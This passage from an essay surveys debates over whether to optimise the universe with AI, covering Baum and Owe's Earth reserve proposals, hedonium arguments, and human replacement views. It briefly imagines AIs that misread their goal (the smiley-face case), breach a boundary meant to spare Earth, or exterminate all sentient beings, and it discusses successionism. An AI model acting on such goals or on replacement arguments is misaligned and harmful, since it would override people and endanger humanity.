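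The argument is also easier to make if value isn't additive. Someone who values variety could think a planet with billions of years of its own history is worth more than one further star full of minds much like those around all the others. A total utilitarian doesn't have this reason to preserve Earth. Baum and Owe concede that they cannot definitively reject optimising Earth as well. They are more dismissive of the opposite view, that people should leave the whole cosmos alone, because they think turning dead planets into living ones is clearly good.

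### Avoiding a war over the universe

If people disagree about what to do with the universe, they may fight over it. Baum and Owe cite a 2020 estimate that the world had about 13,400 nuclear weapons, and worry about a war so destructive that nobody from Earth ever does anything with the cosmos. They discuss two ways such a war could start. People might fight over whether to build the technology at all, as de Garis predicted, or rival groups might race to build it on their own terms.

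The binary could help with the first of these conflicts because opponents of the technology mostly fear what it would do to humans, and the plan leaves humans alone. That would reassure them only if they trusted the builders and expected the technology to work. The binary might help with the second if the rival groups all want humans to survive. Baum and Owe cite evidence that AI ethics and projects to build general AI are mostly centred on humans. For the projects, they rely on a 2020 survey in which Baum, McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy counted 72 of them in 37 countries. Project leaders who said in 2020 that they wanted to benefit humanity might be willing to spare the Earth, but their statements are weak evidence of what they would accept for the rest of the universe.

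Most of the conflict could be over the universe beyond Earth. Two groups that agree to preserve Earth can still disagree completely about whether to fill twenty billion galaxies with pleasure or with ecosystems. Preserving Earth would make losing that conflict less dangerous, since the losers would still have a home, but it wouldn't make winning any less valuable.

A compromise can also be fairer, because nobody who takes part has to accept something they object to. Baum and Owe acknowledge that this achieves little when most of those affected cannot take part. Future people, animals and optimised minds could at best have representatives, and because the decision would determine which of them ever exist, it is unclear whom to represent. Baum has raised related problems with AI systems meant to follow society's combined values. Someone first has to define who belongs to the society, and people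 can manipulate the combined result much as they can a voting system. The preprint contains no procedure for making the decision.

### Insurance against failure

Nobody has tried to optimise a galaxy, and the attempt could go badly wrong. Baum and Owe use the example of an AI that is told to maximise happiness and instead converts everything into smiley faces. A universe of smiley faces might have no moral value. If Earth were kept as a reserve, people and other animals would at least still live there.

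Preserving Earth insures against an AI that fills the optimised region with the wrong thing but respects the boundary. As Baum and Owe note, this protection fails if the AI also breaks through the boundary. The two failures may often occur together, since people who cannot make an AI understand "happiness" could have similar trouble with "preserve Earth and its surroundings".

Some outcomes would be much worse than smiley faces. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, notes that space offers opportunities for both vastly better and vastly worse consequences than Earth alone. The reserve would preserve something of value if the optimised region turned out to be worthless, but it would do little to offset the harm if that region were filled with suffering by mistake.

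### Living together instead

Optimised minds and life from Earth might both benefit from living side by side. Life from Earth might be useful to the optimised minds, although Baum and Owe think this is unlikely if those minds are far superior. The optimised minds might also enjoy having humans and animals around, as pets or historical curiosities. In return, humans could get help with problems they have never solved.

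Baum and Owe reply that without a boundary, nobody would really be preserving Earth, and they doubt there is much value in keeping its life but not the planet. They add that if optimised beings would enjoy having Earth's creatures as pets, those beings might enjoy the whole planet even more as a wildlife reserve. Baum and Owe allow that the boundary could be somewhat blurry, with some contact across it.

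The reply is convincing about ecosystems, which need a place to live, but less so about people, who might prefer brilliant and helpful neighbours even if this changed their way of life. The comparison with a wildlife reserve is also awkward, because people visit reserves to look at animals that have no say in how the place is run. However, mixed living is possible only if the optimised region contains minds that can take part in it, which rules out hedonium.

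### Rings for better values found later

The simplest version of this split assumes that the optimisers know what they want from the start. Baum and Owe suppose instead that they begin just outside the boundary and learn as they work outwards. Eventually they discover better values or methods and realise that everything they have built so far is inferior. They could go back and rebuild it, but then the first optimised minds would face the Difficult Question themselves.

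Baum and Owe suggest applying the same solution again, with the optimisers leaving the first ring as it is and using the improved values beyond it. This would create an "Earth-Cosmos Ternary", with a preserved centre, an older ring and a newer region outside. Further discoveries would add more rings.

How much space this plan leaves to the inferior version depends on when the optimisers discover a better one. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so if they discover it halfway to the furthest point they will reach, they have used only an eighth of the space. If they discover it at 90% of the distance, they have used nearly three quarters. The plan also makes sense only if the older ring contains something worth keeping, unlike, say, a ring of smiley faces.

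Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would all leave at about the same time, so tidy rings would be unlikely. The optimisers would have to send the probes new instructions after launch. Messages at light speed could overtake slower probes on their way to distant galaxies, if the discovery came early enough and the probes would accept new instructions.

### Slices for people who never agree

Philosophers have studied ethics for thousands of years without reaching consensus, and Baum and Owe think moral disagreement might persist even after a long period of further thought. In that case, each group could optimise its own part of the universe. Earth would stay as divided as it is now, and the space beyond it would be split into slices spreading outwards from Earth, one for each set of values. The preprint calls this layout a "pienary".

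The slices needn't be equal. Because galaxies are spread fairly evenly over very large distances, a group's share of the sky as seen from Earth would be roughly its share of the galaxies. With slices, people wouldn't all have to agree on one value, but they would still have to agree on who gets how much. Slices can also be combined with rings, so that each group improves its own slice as it learns more.

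### Leaving room for others

If people should preserve Earth because it has a rich biosphere, they should presumably preserve any other planet that has one. Baum and Owe compare extraterrestrials with Indigenous peoples on Earth, many of whom suffered terribly when outsiders arrived, and hope humanity can avoid repeating this in space. They would leave "exopreserves" around inhabited places, and perhaps around lifeless places of special value. On a map, the optimised region would look like Swiss cheese, so they call the design "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese".

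This version seems more consistent than the original, and it would probably take little from the optimisers. Even if one star in a million had an inhabited planet, reserving all of those stars would use only a millionth of their resources. But they would have to check carefully for life before taking planets apart, and a small self-copying probe may not be good at recognising unfamiliar life.

Preserving other civilisations would still mean optimising everything else according to Earth's values. Baum and Owe call this "ethical geocentrism", which means favouring values only because they come from Earth. Another civilisation might have better values, or values that would be better in combination with Earth's. Baum and Owe imagine a wave of optimisation spreading from Earth, then a second wave from the other civilisation that rebuilds the region according to its better values. Alternatively,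 each civilisation could be the centre of its own set of slices.

The second wave replaces older minds, which conflicts with the reasoning behind the rings, where the optimisers leave older minds in place even after discovering better values. It is hard to see why minds should be replaced when better values come from somewhere else but not when they come from Earth.

The outcome would also depend on which civilisation was stronger. If the civilisation from Earth were more powerful, it would yield to alien values only if humans had made that part of the original plan. If the aliens were more powerful, they could impose their values by force, but then they could probably have optimised the universe already. Baum and Owe mention the possibility that they have, and that Earth sits inside an exopreserve designed to hide this. If the two sides were about equally powerful, which would be an unusual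 coincidence, they would have to negotiate.

None of this provides a way to judge whether alien values are better. Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host", the entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, raises a similar difficulty because it is unclear how much anyone can infer about what such entities would want. *What can we say about the cosmic host* points out that evolutionary biology and ecology give reasons to be careful about assuming that extraterrestrials would be rational.

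### Staying at home

In the basic binary, life from Earth never spreads beyond the reserve. This is a large sacrifice for anyone who sees the expansion of life as good in itself, and Owe has argued elsewhere for almost the opposite. She would have humans establish flourishing ecosystems across the universe, on other planets or on new bodies built for the purpose. These ecosystems would start from Earth's example and then evolve in their own directions, producing what *Greening the Universe*, GCRI's summary of her argument, calls "weird and beautiful Earths".

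Baum and Owe add in a footnote that optimising the rest of the universe would prevent life from Earth from expanding only if that life had no role in the optimisation. If the goal outside the boundary were ecological flourishing, the optimisers could use Earth's species as their starting material. But they would keep only the species that served the goal, which might not include humans.

People inside the reserve might also want to leave it. A civilisation with the whole Milky Way could grow for a very long time before the boundary limited its growth, but one confined to the Solar System would reach that point much sooner. Its members would then live under a limit that others had accepted for them, perhaps millions of years before they were born.

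## Optimise everything, with no reserve

Strict optimisers would set aside neither Earth nor the Milky Way as a reserve for humans. Few people defend this view in full, and the best argument for it comes from someone who would prefer to keep the reserve.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, Häggström imagines Bostrom finishing the programming of a superintelligent AI. One setting makes hedonium everywhere, and the other spares the Milky Way. The outcomes differ only in that galaxy, which could hold perhaps 10²⁴ thriving beings for trillions of years if spared, or 10⁴⁵ even happier ones for about as long if not. Häggström suggests that sparing the galaxy would be far more immoral than any other act on Earth.

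Bostrom called the compromise nearly as good "in fractional terms". On Häggström's numbers, a hundred billion other galaxies would hold 10⁵⁶ beings, so the reserve would reduce the total by only one part in a hundred billion. But the absolute loss is about 10⁴⁵ beings, and it would be the same if there were no other galaxies. Häggström compares the appeal to fractions with justifying a murder on the grounds that more than seven billion other people are still alive.

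A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that describing a future as worth a tiny fraction of the best possible one may make it sound barren, even though it could be today's world with all the harm and pain removed.

### Why the other galaxies cancel out

Häggström's argument works only if value is additive, which means that the value of a universe is the sum of the values of its parts, and that the value of each part doesn't depend on what the others contain. Let *R* be the value of all the other galaxies, *H* the value of the Milky Way as hedonium, and *P* its value as a preserve. The difference between the two settings is then

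(*R* + *H*) − (*R* + *P*) = *H* − *P*

and *R* has disappeared. Total utilitarians accept this, but people who would preserve Earth for the sake of variety might not.

The murder analogy supports additivity to some extent, since few people think a life is worth less because the population is large. But a murderer kills someone who exists, whereas sparing the Milky Way only prevents 10⁴⁵ beings from coming into existence. Optimising the Milky Way too would kill people. The analogy shows that affecting only a small fraction of a population is a poor excuse for a wrong, but it doesn't show that failing to create someone is a wrong.

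Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, and doesn't say that he would choose the hedonium. He admits that he might give in to the argument from fractions. But he objects that this preference is inconsistent with placing great weight on morality.

Whether he is right depends on whether morality requires people to produce as much value as possible, as it does in Bostrom's example. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-term future, MacAskill (2025) treats good outcomes as one moral consideration among several and doesn't claim that people must always maximise them, whatever the sacrifice or the means. On such a view, people could admit that keeping the reserve means losing an enormous amount of value and still be allowed to keep it.

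This reply is harder to defend when the loss is so large. Most people think they may buy a holiday instead of giving the money to a stranger, but not that they may let a million strangers die for it. If a theory lets people give their own group's interests a fixed extra weight, they would have to count at least 10²¹ times as much to justify the reserve on Häggström's numbers. A strict rule against killing is a stronger reply, since no number of happy beings would override it. However, it protects only people who already exist, and an optimiser could obey it by waiting for them to die.

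### Extinction without killing

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) proposes something close to this. He thinks that once people can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. People could have artificial successors instead of children, or each human generation could be much smaller than the one before.

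He begins by assuming that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out of them the flaws that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that can't be satisfied.

The moral part of the argument starts from a principle most people accept, that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice also affects who will be born. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept a duty to greatly benefit future generations when the sacrifice is comparatively small. If a choice determines who will exist, a worse future usually isn't worse for any particular person, because different people would have lived in the better one. Causing a worse future must therefore be wrong because a better one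 was available, and a better one is also available when people decline to create happier successors. He adds that almost any policy has some bad effects in the far future, so nobody could justify a policy unless its good effects counted too.

One of the three objections Shiller considers is that imperfections give human lives depth. He replies that a designer could include whatever imperfections make life better, and that evolution is unlikely to have hit on the ideal amount. Parents don't teach their children to be bad with money so that they will value solvency more later. Another objection is that people could improve themselves instead. Shiller expects that starting from scratch would be easier than repairing the human body, and adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

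The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He answers that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. But he allows that a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities. With 10²² stars within reach, the whole Solar System would be a token amount, so this concession would leave room for a reserve much like the smaller ones Baum and Owe consider.

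Someone who accepts Häggström's argument could not make that concession so easily, or even wait for a gradual extinction. If each generation were half the size of the last, today's eight billion people would dwindle to one person in 33 generations, or about a thousand years. On Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star, leaving the Sun to humans for that long would mean forgoing 10²⁸ years of happy life. Everyone alive today will live less than 10¹² years in total. An optimiser who counts only absolute losses therefore has a strong reason to hurry, and would find Shiller's ban on force hard to keep.

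Consent is a further difficulty. Shiller says that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for humanity to do, but he leaves open whether it is a duty and would not stop anyone from having children. If some families kept having children, humans would not die out.

People might also refuse because they want to protect what already exists. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen notes that some philosophers think it is important to conserve existing things of value, including humanity. On that view, a population of better beings wouldn't make up for the loss of humanity. Shiller regards attachment to one's own species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. That seems hasty, because people can want their community to continue without thinking that outsiders matter less. But this reason only supports a reserve large enough for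 the community to last, which may be much smaller than a galaxy.

### Happiness in any form

In *Who Cares?*, an article mainly about global heating, Tännsjö (2021) starts from the belief that human extinction would be terrible. He wants humanity to survive so that there can be as many happy beings as possible for as long as possible. He then imagines that he is the last human, and that humanity is about to be replaced by a species of smaller, happier and more intelligent beings who need fewer resources to live well. His own early death would be bad, because he would miss many happy years. But he thinks the end of his species would add nothing to the loss, because happiness counts in the same way whoever has it.

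This argument supports replacement more directly than Shiller's does, because it gives no reason to conserve anything about humanity. It less clearly supports bringing replacement about, since in Tännsjö's example the successors are already on their way and nobody has to decide whether humanity should make room for them.

Tännsjö also defends the additive view behind Häggström's argument. The best-known difficulty with this view is that it implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion extremely happy people. Tännsjö accepts this conclusion. He would choose an indefinite future of lives just worth living over a happy end to humanity with ten billion people in the last generation, if the long future contained more happiness in total.

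Tännsjö thinks the alternatives are worse. If only average happiness matters, it would be good to add miserable people to a world where everyone else is even more miserable. Another proposal is that lives below some level of happiness make the world worse, even if they are worth living. It could then be better to torture one person than to create a large number of fairly happy people. Someone who rejects the strict optimiser's arithmetic needs another way to compare populations, and he is right that the obvious alternatives have ugly consequences.

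The same arithmetic could lead to an empty universe. Häggström imagines an AI discovering that every possible sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The greatest possible total would then be zero, with no sentient beings, so the AI would try to exterminate everyone. Tännsjö argues that most human lives are slightly positive, since moderate happiness helps creatures keep going, but he admits that this is evolutionary speculation.

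### The hedonium shockwave

The most enthusiastic version of the view appears in *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The "shockwave" would be a front of self-copying probes that spread at close to light speed and turn matter into hedonium. The post argues that this is the ultimate goal of utilitarianism. It says so much pleasure is at stake that even slightly raising the chance of reaching this goal would be worth more than almost any other good work, although the technology may be thousands of years away.

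Yet the proposal makes an exception for every solar system that contains life. This would make the idea less frightening and provide a hedge in case something besides pleasure matters. One commenter was willing to let others make hedonium with their own share but objected to handing over 99.9999% of the universe, preferring to fill a lot of space with art, culture and diverse minds. Another thought the plan was a bad idea for anyone not "extraordinarily confident" in their ethics. A third said that research on hedonium would be premature, and that someone who wanted it should work on human survival and better spacecraft.

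The philosopher David Pearce argues in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all the matter they can reach, including humans and other animals, into utilitronium. Utilitronium is matter optimised for bliss, much the same thing as hedonium. He thinks people find the idea unappealing partly because they expect to lose themselves in it. But few people complain that intense pleasure goes on too long or makes them forget who they are, so he wonders whether people would still object once they had experienced it.

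Pearce nevertheless suggests sparing the biosphere, or whatever civilisation replaces it. He describes this as theoretically inelegant but effective in practice, since most people who refuse to become utilitronium would presumably not care about lifeless matter far away. So Häggström, Shiller, the forum author and Pearce all make some allowance for humans, despite arguing for more radical conclusions. This suggests that the strict view has very little support even among the people most willing to consider it, although it doesn't refute the view, because an intuition in favour of one's own species could be mistaken.

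Recent debate is more often about who should inherit the future than about making full use of every galaxy. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the idea of letting AIs succeed humanity has gradually gained momentum, though some "AI successionists" explicitly oppose harming people. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* gives the example of replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an AI model made by Anthropic. That would end humanity without maximising anything. The commenter would be very suspicious of a formula for value that gave its highest score to a uniform cloud of gas.

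*Eigenism* (2026) rejects the utilitarian argument for replacement, arguing that well-being has moral weight only when it is connected to a community, and that individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to the group. A flood of interchangeable digital minds would then add much less value than a utilitarian would count. This blocks the argument from numbers, but taken literally it would also seem to make the suffering of an isolated mind matter less, which is hard to believe.

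### What a limit on value would change

If value has an upper limit, the last galaxy may add very little. Let *n* be the number of happy beings, and let *K* be the number needed to get halfway to the limit. A simple curve with this property is

*V* = *n* / (*n* + *K*)

where the limit is 1. The table applies it to Häggström's numbers. The middle column shows what 10⁴⁵ beings in the Milky Way would add if all the other galaxies were empty, and the right-hand column what they would add if the other galaxies already held 10⁵⁶.

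| Beings needed to get halfway to the limit | Added if the other galaxies are empty | Added if the other galaxies are full |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴⁵ (one optimised galaxy) | 50% of the limit | 10⁻²² of the limit |
| 10⁵⁶ (all the other galaxies) | 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10⁶⁷ (far more than anyone could create) | 10⁻²² | 10⁻²² |

In the first row, the other galaxies no longer cancel out. Filling them makes the Milky Way's contribution five billion trillion times smaller. But the contribution is still above zero in every row, so a limit alone doesn't reverse Häggström's result, and someone who cares only about *V* should convert the Milky Way anyway.

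It can do so if something else matters too. Suppose that keeping humanity alive has a separate value, equal to that of the first 10³⁰ happy beings in an otherwise empty universe. In the first row this is worth ten million times as much as the last galaxy of hedonium, so people should keep the reserve. In the other two rows the hedonium is worth more, by a factor of over a hundred trillion. The argument for a reserve therefore needs a low limit, as well as some value that hedonium cannot provide. (The logarithmic example used earlier for human value has no limit, but it relies on the same idea of diminishing returns.)

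*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, examines whether such a limit is plausible. They call a moral view "fussy" if very few futures would achieve more than half the value of the best feasible one. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. To come close to the best future, people would have to use nearly all the other galaxies too, in almost exactly the best way. On these views the reserve matters little. If the optimisers made everything outside it just 1% less valuable than it could be, they would lose as much value as they could have created in 200 million reserves the size of the Milky Way.

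Proportional views also favour extreme gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", a wonderful society confined to the Solar System, with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a proportional view, the gamble is vastly better. This implication is one of the main reasons to think that value has a limit.

However, a limit on the value of the whole universe would barely help. The universe beyond our reach is probably enormous and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. If so, everything people from Earth could do would move the total only a short way along the curve, and a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. The view would then behave like a proportional one, as in the bottom row of the table.

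The limit would have to apply to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this leads to strange choices. Someone with this view might reject a plan because of how much of the value humanity would be responsible for, even if the plan offered at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching any given level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels.

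It also matters how the view counts bad things. Suppose that good and bad things have separate limits of the same size, and that one solar system's worth of either gets more than halfway to its limit. Then even if people filled all 10²² stars, using one part in 10²² badly would stop the future from achieving half of the possible value. This is awkward for supporters of a reserve, because the low limit that makes the last galaxy of hedonium unimportant also makes a small amount of suffering extremely important. A Milky Way full of humans and wild animals would contain a good deal of suffering. If one part in 250 billion of that galaxy were bad, that would be about a solar system's worth.

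Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this problem but creates another. If millions of galaxies of good things exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad ones, adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would raise the future from no better than extinction to mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to accept, so they doubt that any plausible view is easy to satisfy.

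Someone who is unsure whether value has a limit must also decide how much is at stake on each view. One method gives the best feasible future the same score on every view, much like the 0 to 1 scale used earlier to calculate a human share. Moorhouse and MacAskill criticise this method. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery should have reduced the weight people gave to views on which value has no limit to less than a billionth of what it was, even in choices about outcomes of a fixed size, which seems absurd. On the methods they find more plausible, more is at stake on the unlimited views when every option is better than extinction. This supports the strict optimiser, though Moorhouse and MacAskill don't press the point because comparisons between moral theories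 are so uncertain.

### If value could be infinite

Infinite value would upset all these calculations. The universe may be infinite, and it may already contain infinitely many happy beings. The total value would then be infinite whether people filled the Milky Way with hedonium, kept it as a reserve or left every galaxy alone, because adding 10⁴⁵ beings to an infinite number doesn't make it larger. If there were also infinitely many miserable beings, the total would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

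Häggström's argument could still hold, because it compares the outcomes place by place and doesn't need a total. People from Earth can change only a finite region, so everything beyond it is the same in each outcome and cancels out.

The situation is worse if people might be able to create infinite value themselves. Even a 0.001% chance of an infinite amount has infinite expected value, so a fully optimised universe, a universe with a human reserve and an untouched one would all have the same infinite expected value if each left some chance of success. People could instead choose the option most likely to succeed, but then the slightest improvement in that chance would outweigh 10⁴⁵ happy beings. The strict optimiser might have to turn the Milky Way into laboratories rather than hedonium, and supporters of a reserve would have to show that it did not lower the chance of success.

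Moorhouse and MacAskill, who raise this possibility in a footnote, expect steeply diminishing returns because a civilisation would try the most promising methods first. The last galaxy might then add almost nothing to the chance of success, but on this rule even a tiny increase would decide the question. A limit on value avoids infinite expected values. But if the limit applies to the universe as a whole, and there is already infinite happiness elsewhere, the total may already have reached it, and nothing anyone did with the Milky Way would make a difference.

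## Leave most of the universe unoptimised

Supporters of a human reserve and strict optimisers disagree about one galaxy, or even one solar system, but both would optimise nearly all the rest. Other people would leave the rest unoptimised, though they disagree about what should happen to it. Some want lifeless galaxies to stay lifeless, and others want to fill them with forests.

### Beings with stronger claims than ours

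Nicholas Agar opposes creating beings to whom humans would owe too much. As Shulman and Bostrom describe it, his argument concerns "posthumans" with some combination of greater moral status, power and potential for well-being than humans have. Such beings could have the strongest claim to anything scarce, even if meeting that claim left humans with nothing. This may give humans a reason not to create posthumans that an impartial observer from another galaxy might not share.

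Such claims could arise without utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that taxes an automated economy to pay everyone a basic income. If digital minds qualify and can copy themselves quickly, an equal payment will shrink until no human can live on it. If the government instead gives equal weight to equal benefits, the money will go to whoever is cheapest to keep alive, so it will support a digital mind for a year rather than a human for a day. Some philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, also think a being could have higher moral status than a human, so that its interests would count for more even if they were no stronger.

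Agar takes these claims seriously. Someone who thought humans could simply favour their own kind wouldn't need Agar's argument. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such favouritism might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy once digital minds exist. Refusing to create digital minds avoids that charge because there would be none to mistreat.

The obvious reply is that the universe has plenty for everyone. This works if optimised minds base their claims on need, since beings who already have twenty billion galaxies can't demand the Solar System as well. But if they base their claims on capacity to benefit, they can still demand it, because they would make better use of it than humans and a growing population would always have a use for more.

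So Agar's worry is most serious if benefits alone determine what we should do. But a theory on which they do would usually treat the failure to create super-beneficiaries as an enormous loss. His supporters therefore need a theory on which super-beneficiaries count fully once they exist but not at all before then.

### Making people happy, or making happy people

A person-affecting view fits that description. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". On such a view, people have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm existing people.

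The strict version's awkward result for climate policy is hard to avoid. If limits on warming burden people now alive, the strict version may even give them a reason to do nothing. Counting everyone who will exist whichever policy is chosen doesn't help much, because a serious climate policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, hardly anyone would exist both with the policy and without it. The worse future is then worse for nobody in particular, as in Shiller's argument.

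The same reasoning weakens the case against super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the strict view would presumably include no duty to avoid creating them if the humans who suffered belonged to a future generation, since the choice would also change which humans came to exist. Agar therefore can't use this view to rule out creating super-beneficiaries if the technology is centuries away. Under the strict view, people may leave the galaxies empty, but they aren't always required to.

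Most people would prefer a milder view, such as one that gives existing people extra weight but doesn't always put them first. That would justify climate policy but lend little support to Agar's position. One star could support 10²⁵ minds. If each of them had as much at stake as each person now alive, existing people would need a million billion times the usual weight to justify leaving that star alone.

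Asymmetric views give a stronger reason to refuse. On these views, for which Shulman and Bostrom cite Johann Frick, creating a happy being does no good, but creating a miserable one is wrong. People should make large sacrifices to avoid creating minds that suffer terribly. If something went wrong with one in a billion of the minds around an optimised star, 10¹⁶ minds would be miserable, more than a million for each person on Earth, and the happiness of the others would not make up for their misery.

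Taken strictly, this argument also counts against a human reserve. The reserve would contain some miserable lives, and the happy lives of future people couldn't make up for those either. The best reserve would then be one where nobody had children, unless people now alive needed them to.

Other asymmetric views, for which Shulman and Bostrom cite Teruji Thomas, require only that the future contain at least as much well-being as suffering. Happiness matters until it offsets the suffering, and extra happiness beyond that point has no moral importance. Häggström guessed that a preserved Milky Way could hold 10²⁴ beings. Even if all of them were miserable, the minds around one optimised star could offset their suffering if each mind were at least a tenth as happy as each being was miserable. These views would therefore support a small optimised region in a mostly unoptimised universe, which reverses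 the proportions in Bostrom's compromise.

### Leaving dead worlds alone

The galaxies themselves have no value in any of these arguments, but Holmes Rolston values them. Besides defending Earth's evolutionary history, he argued in 1986 that people should leave extraterrestrial places as they are. According to Baum and Owe, his reason is that natural processes are the creative forces behind everything in the universe, including life on Earth, and so have value even where nothing lives. Tony Milligan made a similar case in 2015.

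"Natural" here means unaltered by a technological civilisation. Nobody could keep the cosmos exactly as it is, because it changes constantly. Stars may explode and galaxies may collide, but people from Earth shouldn't take them apart.

Milligan has also argued for preserving extraterrestrial landscapes because they are beautiful. Baum and Owe think this is a weaker reason, since the cosmic genie might be able to make the landscapes more beautiful. Milligan and James Schwartz raise a different objection, that it would be geocentric to impose Earth's ideas of value on other places. This is an odd complaint about lifeless planets, where there are no values to override, and the belief that untouched nature is precious also comes from Earth.

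Baum and Owe's main reply is that a living planet is better than a dead one. They find it almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good.

That comparison does little to resolve the disagreement, because Rolston would be just as appalled by the destruction of Earth. Baum and Owe have to show that an engineered second Earth would be worth more than the natural history it interrupted. Most people would probably agree with them about one barren rock. Their reply is also a better argument for spreading life than for hedonium, because a rock turned into hedonium would still have no forests or animals.

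A preservationist could still object to converting every dead world. But if these worlds are valuable for the kinds of process they contain, a few thousand untouched galaxies would preserve examples of nearly all of them. The case for protecting all twenty billion galaxies requires each barren planet to matter for its own sake, however many others resemble it, which is much harder to believe.

Some people might refuse out of caution instead, because nobody can be certain how the cosmos ought to be. Baum and Owe answer that almost every important decision involves some uncertainty, and that people must be able to act anyway. This is true of ordinary decisions, but few of those are as large or as hard to undo as this one.

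### Other Earths

Andrea Owe shares much of Rolston's outlook but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In the version of her chapter on GCRI's website, which gives her own views, not the institute's, she argues that the time for leaving nature alone is over. She defends *ecocentrism*, which places the highest value on whole living systems, including their rocks, rivers and history, but also values the organisms within them. Since the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, anyone who wants the story of life to continue must want it to continue elsewhere.

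Owe wants large and complex environments in which many kinds of life can flourish, not just hardy microbes sent to other planets. She thinks habitats built from scratch might be better than converted planets, because they would disturb fewer existing worlds and could move away from danger. She supports protecting extraterrestrial nature, but puts nature from Earth first when the two conflict, with special care where there is alien life.

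She would leave "billions" of planets as they are. With perhaps 10²² stars within reach, her proposal could mean converting only a few worlds or almost all of them.

The most serious objection concerns suffering. *The harm they inflict when values conflict* (Mosquera, 2015) argues that diversity is a relation between things and not a good in itself, though it can be useful, for instance by keeping ecosystems stable. Efforts to promote it, such as culling invasive species or bringing back predators, can cause a great deal of pain and death. If each new Earth had predators, parasites and famines, a billion of them would have a billion times as many victims as one, so someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness would rather leave the planets lifeless.

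Owe includes reducing suffering among the challenges facing designers of new Earths, and admits in a footnote that a future of strange hybrid beings could bring "utter horror". Designers could perhaps leave out predation, but they would then need another way to control animal numbers. More intervention would leave less room for the free evolution that she values.

### What variety is worth

Owe asks how a future with one form of being could be better than one with trillions of forms. *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024) examines whether variety has value apart from its uses. It begins with Thomas Aquinas's remark that even if an angel is better than a stone, two angels may not be better than an angel and a stone.

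To test the idea, Baum and Owe imagine that the universe is about to vanish, except for a capsule with room for three objects. The choices are a blargh, a criftula and a dombit. Nobody knows anything about them except that they differ. Baum and Owe would send one of each, and would still hope for that result if the choice were random. Nobody will ever see or use the objects, so they conclude that the variety itself must be valuable. They are less sure about bad things, but tentatively think that if the capsule had to hold three people in excruciating pain, it would be better for all three to have the same kind of pain.

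They then return to the genie and suppose that repeating one pattern of matter everywhere would produce the most well-being. One of them would accept the repetition and use diversity only to break ties. The other would give up some well-being for more diversity, but not much. So neither would leave most of the universe unoptimised for the sake of variety alone.

How much well-being they would have to give up also depends on how they measure diversity. If they simply count kinds, they would give up very little, since a million different civilisations with a star each would take up one part in 10¹⁶ of the stars. But many definitions also reward balance, meaning similar amounts of each kind. One measure from ecology, the "effective" number of kinds, is one divided by the chance that two randomly chosen places hold the same kind of thing. The table applies this measure to a universe shared between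 hedonium and a million other kinds of civilisation.

| Share of the universe given to hedonium | Kinds present | Effective number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 99.99%, with the rest split evenly | 1,000,001 | 1.0002 |
| 50%, with the rest split evenly | 1,000,001 | about 4 |
| The same share as every other kind | 1,000,001 | 1,000,001 |

By this measure, a universe with 99.99% hedonium is hardly more diverse than one with nothing else. Baum and Owe wouldn't insist on perfect balance, because they think some unevenness makes a large collection more interesting. Offered a hundred objects, they would choose about 80 to 90 kinds, with more of some than of others. But anyone who cares a lot about balance cannot accept hedonium nearly everywhere, even if a varied reserve is kept.

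Variety could also be useful. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post, describes a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen defend moral diversity, within limits that exclude Nazis. When people care intensely about different things, society can pursue more goals, and a few people with unusual moral ideas may turn out to be right. If the wrong pattern filled the universe, there might be nobody left to notice. This is a good reason to keep many thinking communities, though it would no longer apply if people became certain about what is valuable.

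### A refusal, or a richer goal

A universe full of varied life might still be an optimised universe. *Being nicer than Clippy*, an essay on AI risk, describes a picture it attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AIs want to fill the universe with paperclips and humans want to fill it with "Fun". Fun is a better goal than paperclips, but the humans in this picture would also turn every galaxy into whatever they like best.

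Owe's proposal is openly a form of optimisation, by which she means making something the best it can be. It could serve as the goal for the region beyond Earth in the Earth-cosmos binary. She and a supporter of hedonium would both use the genie, but for different goals.

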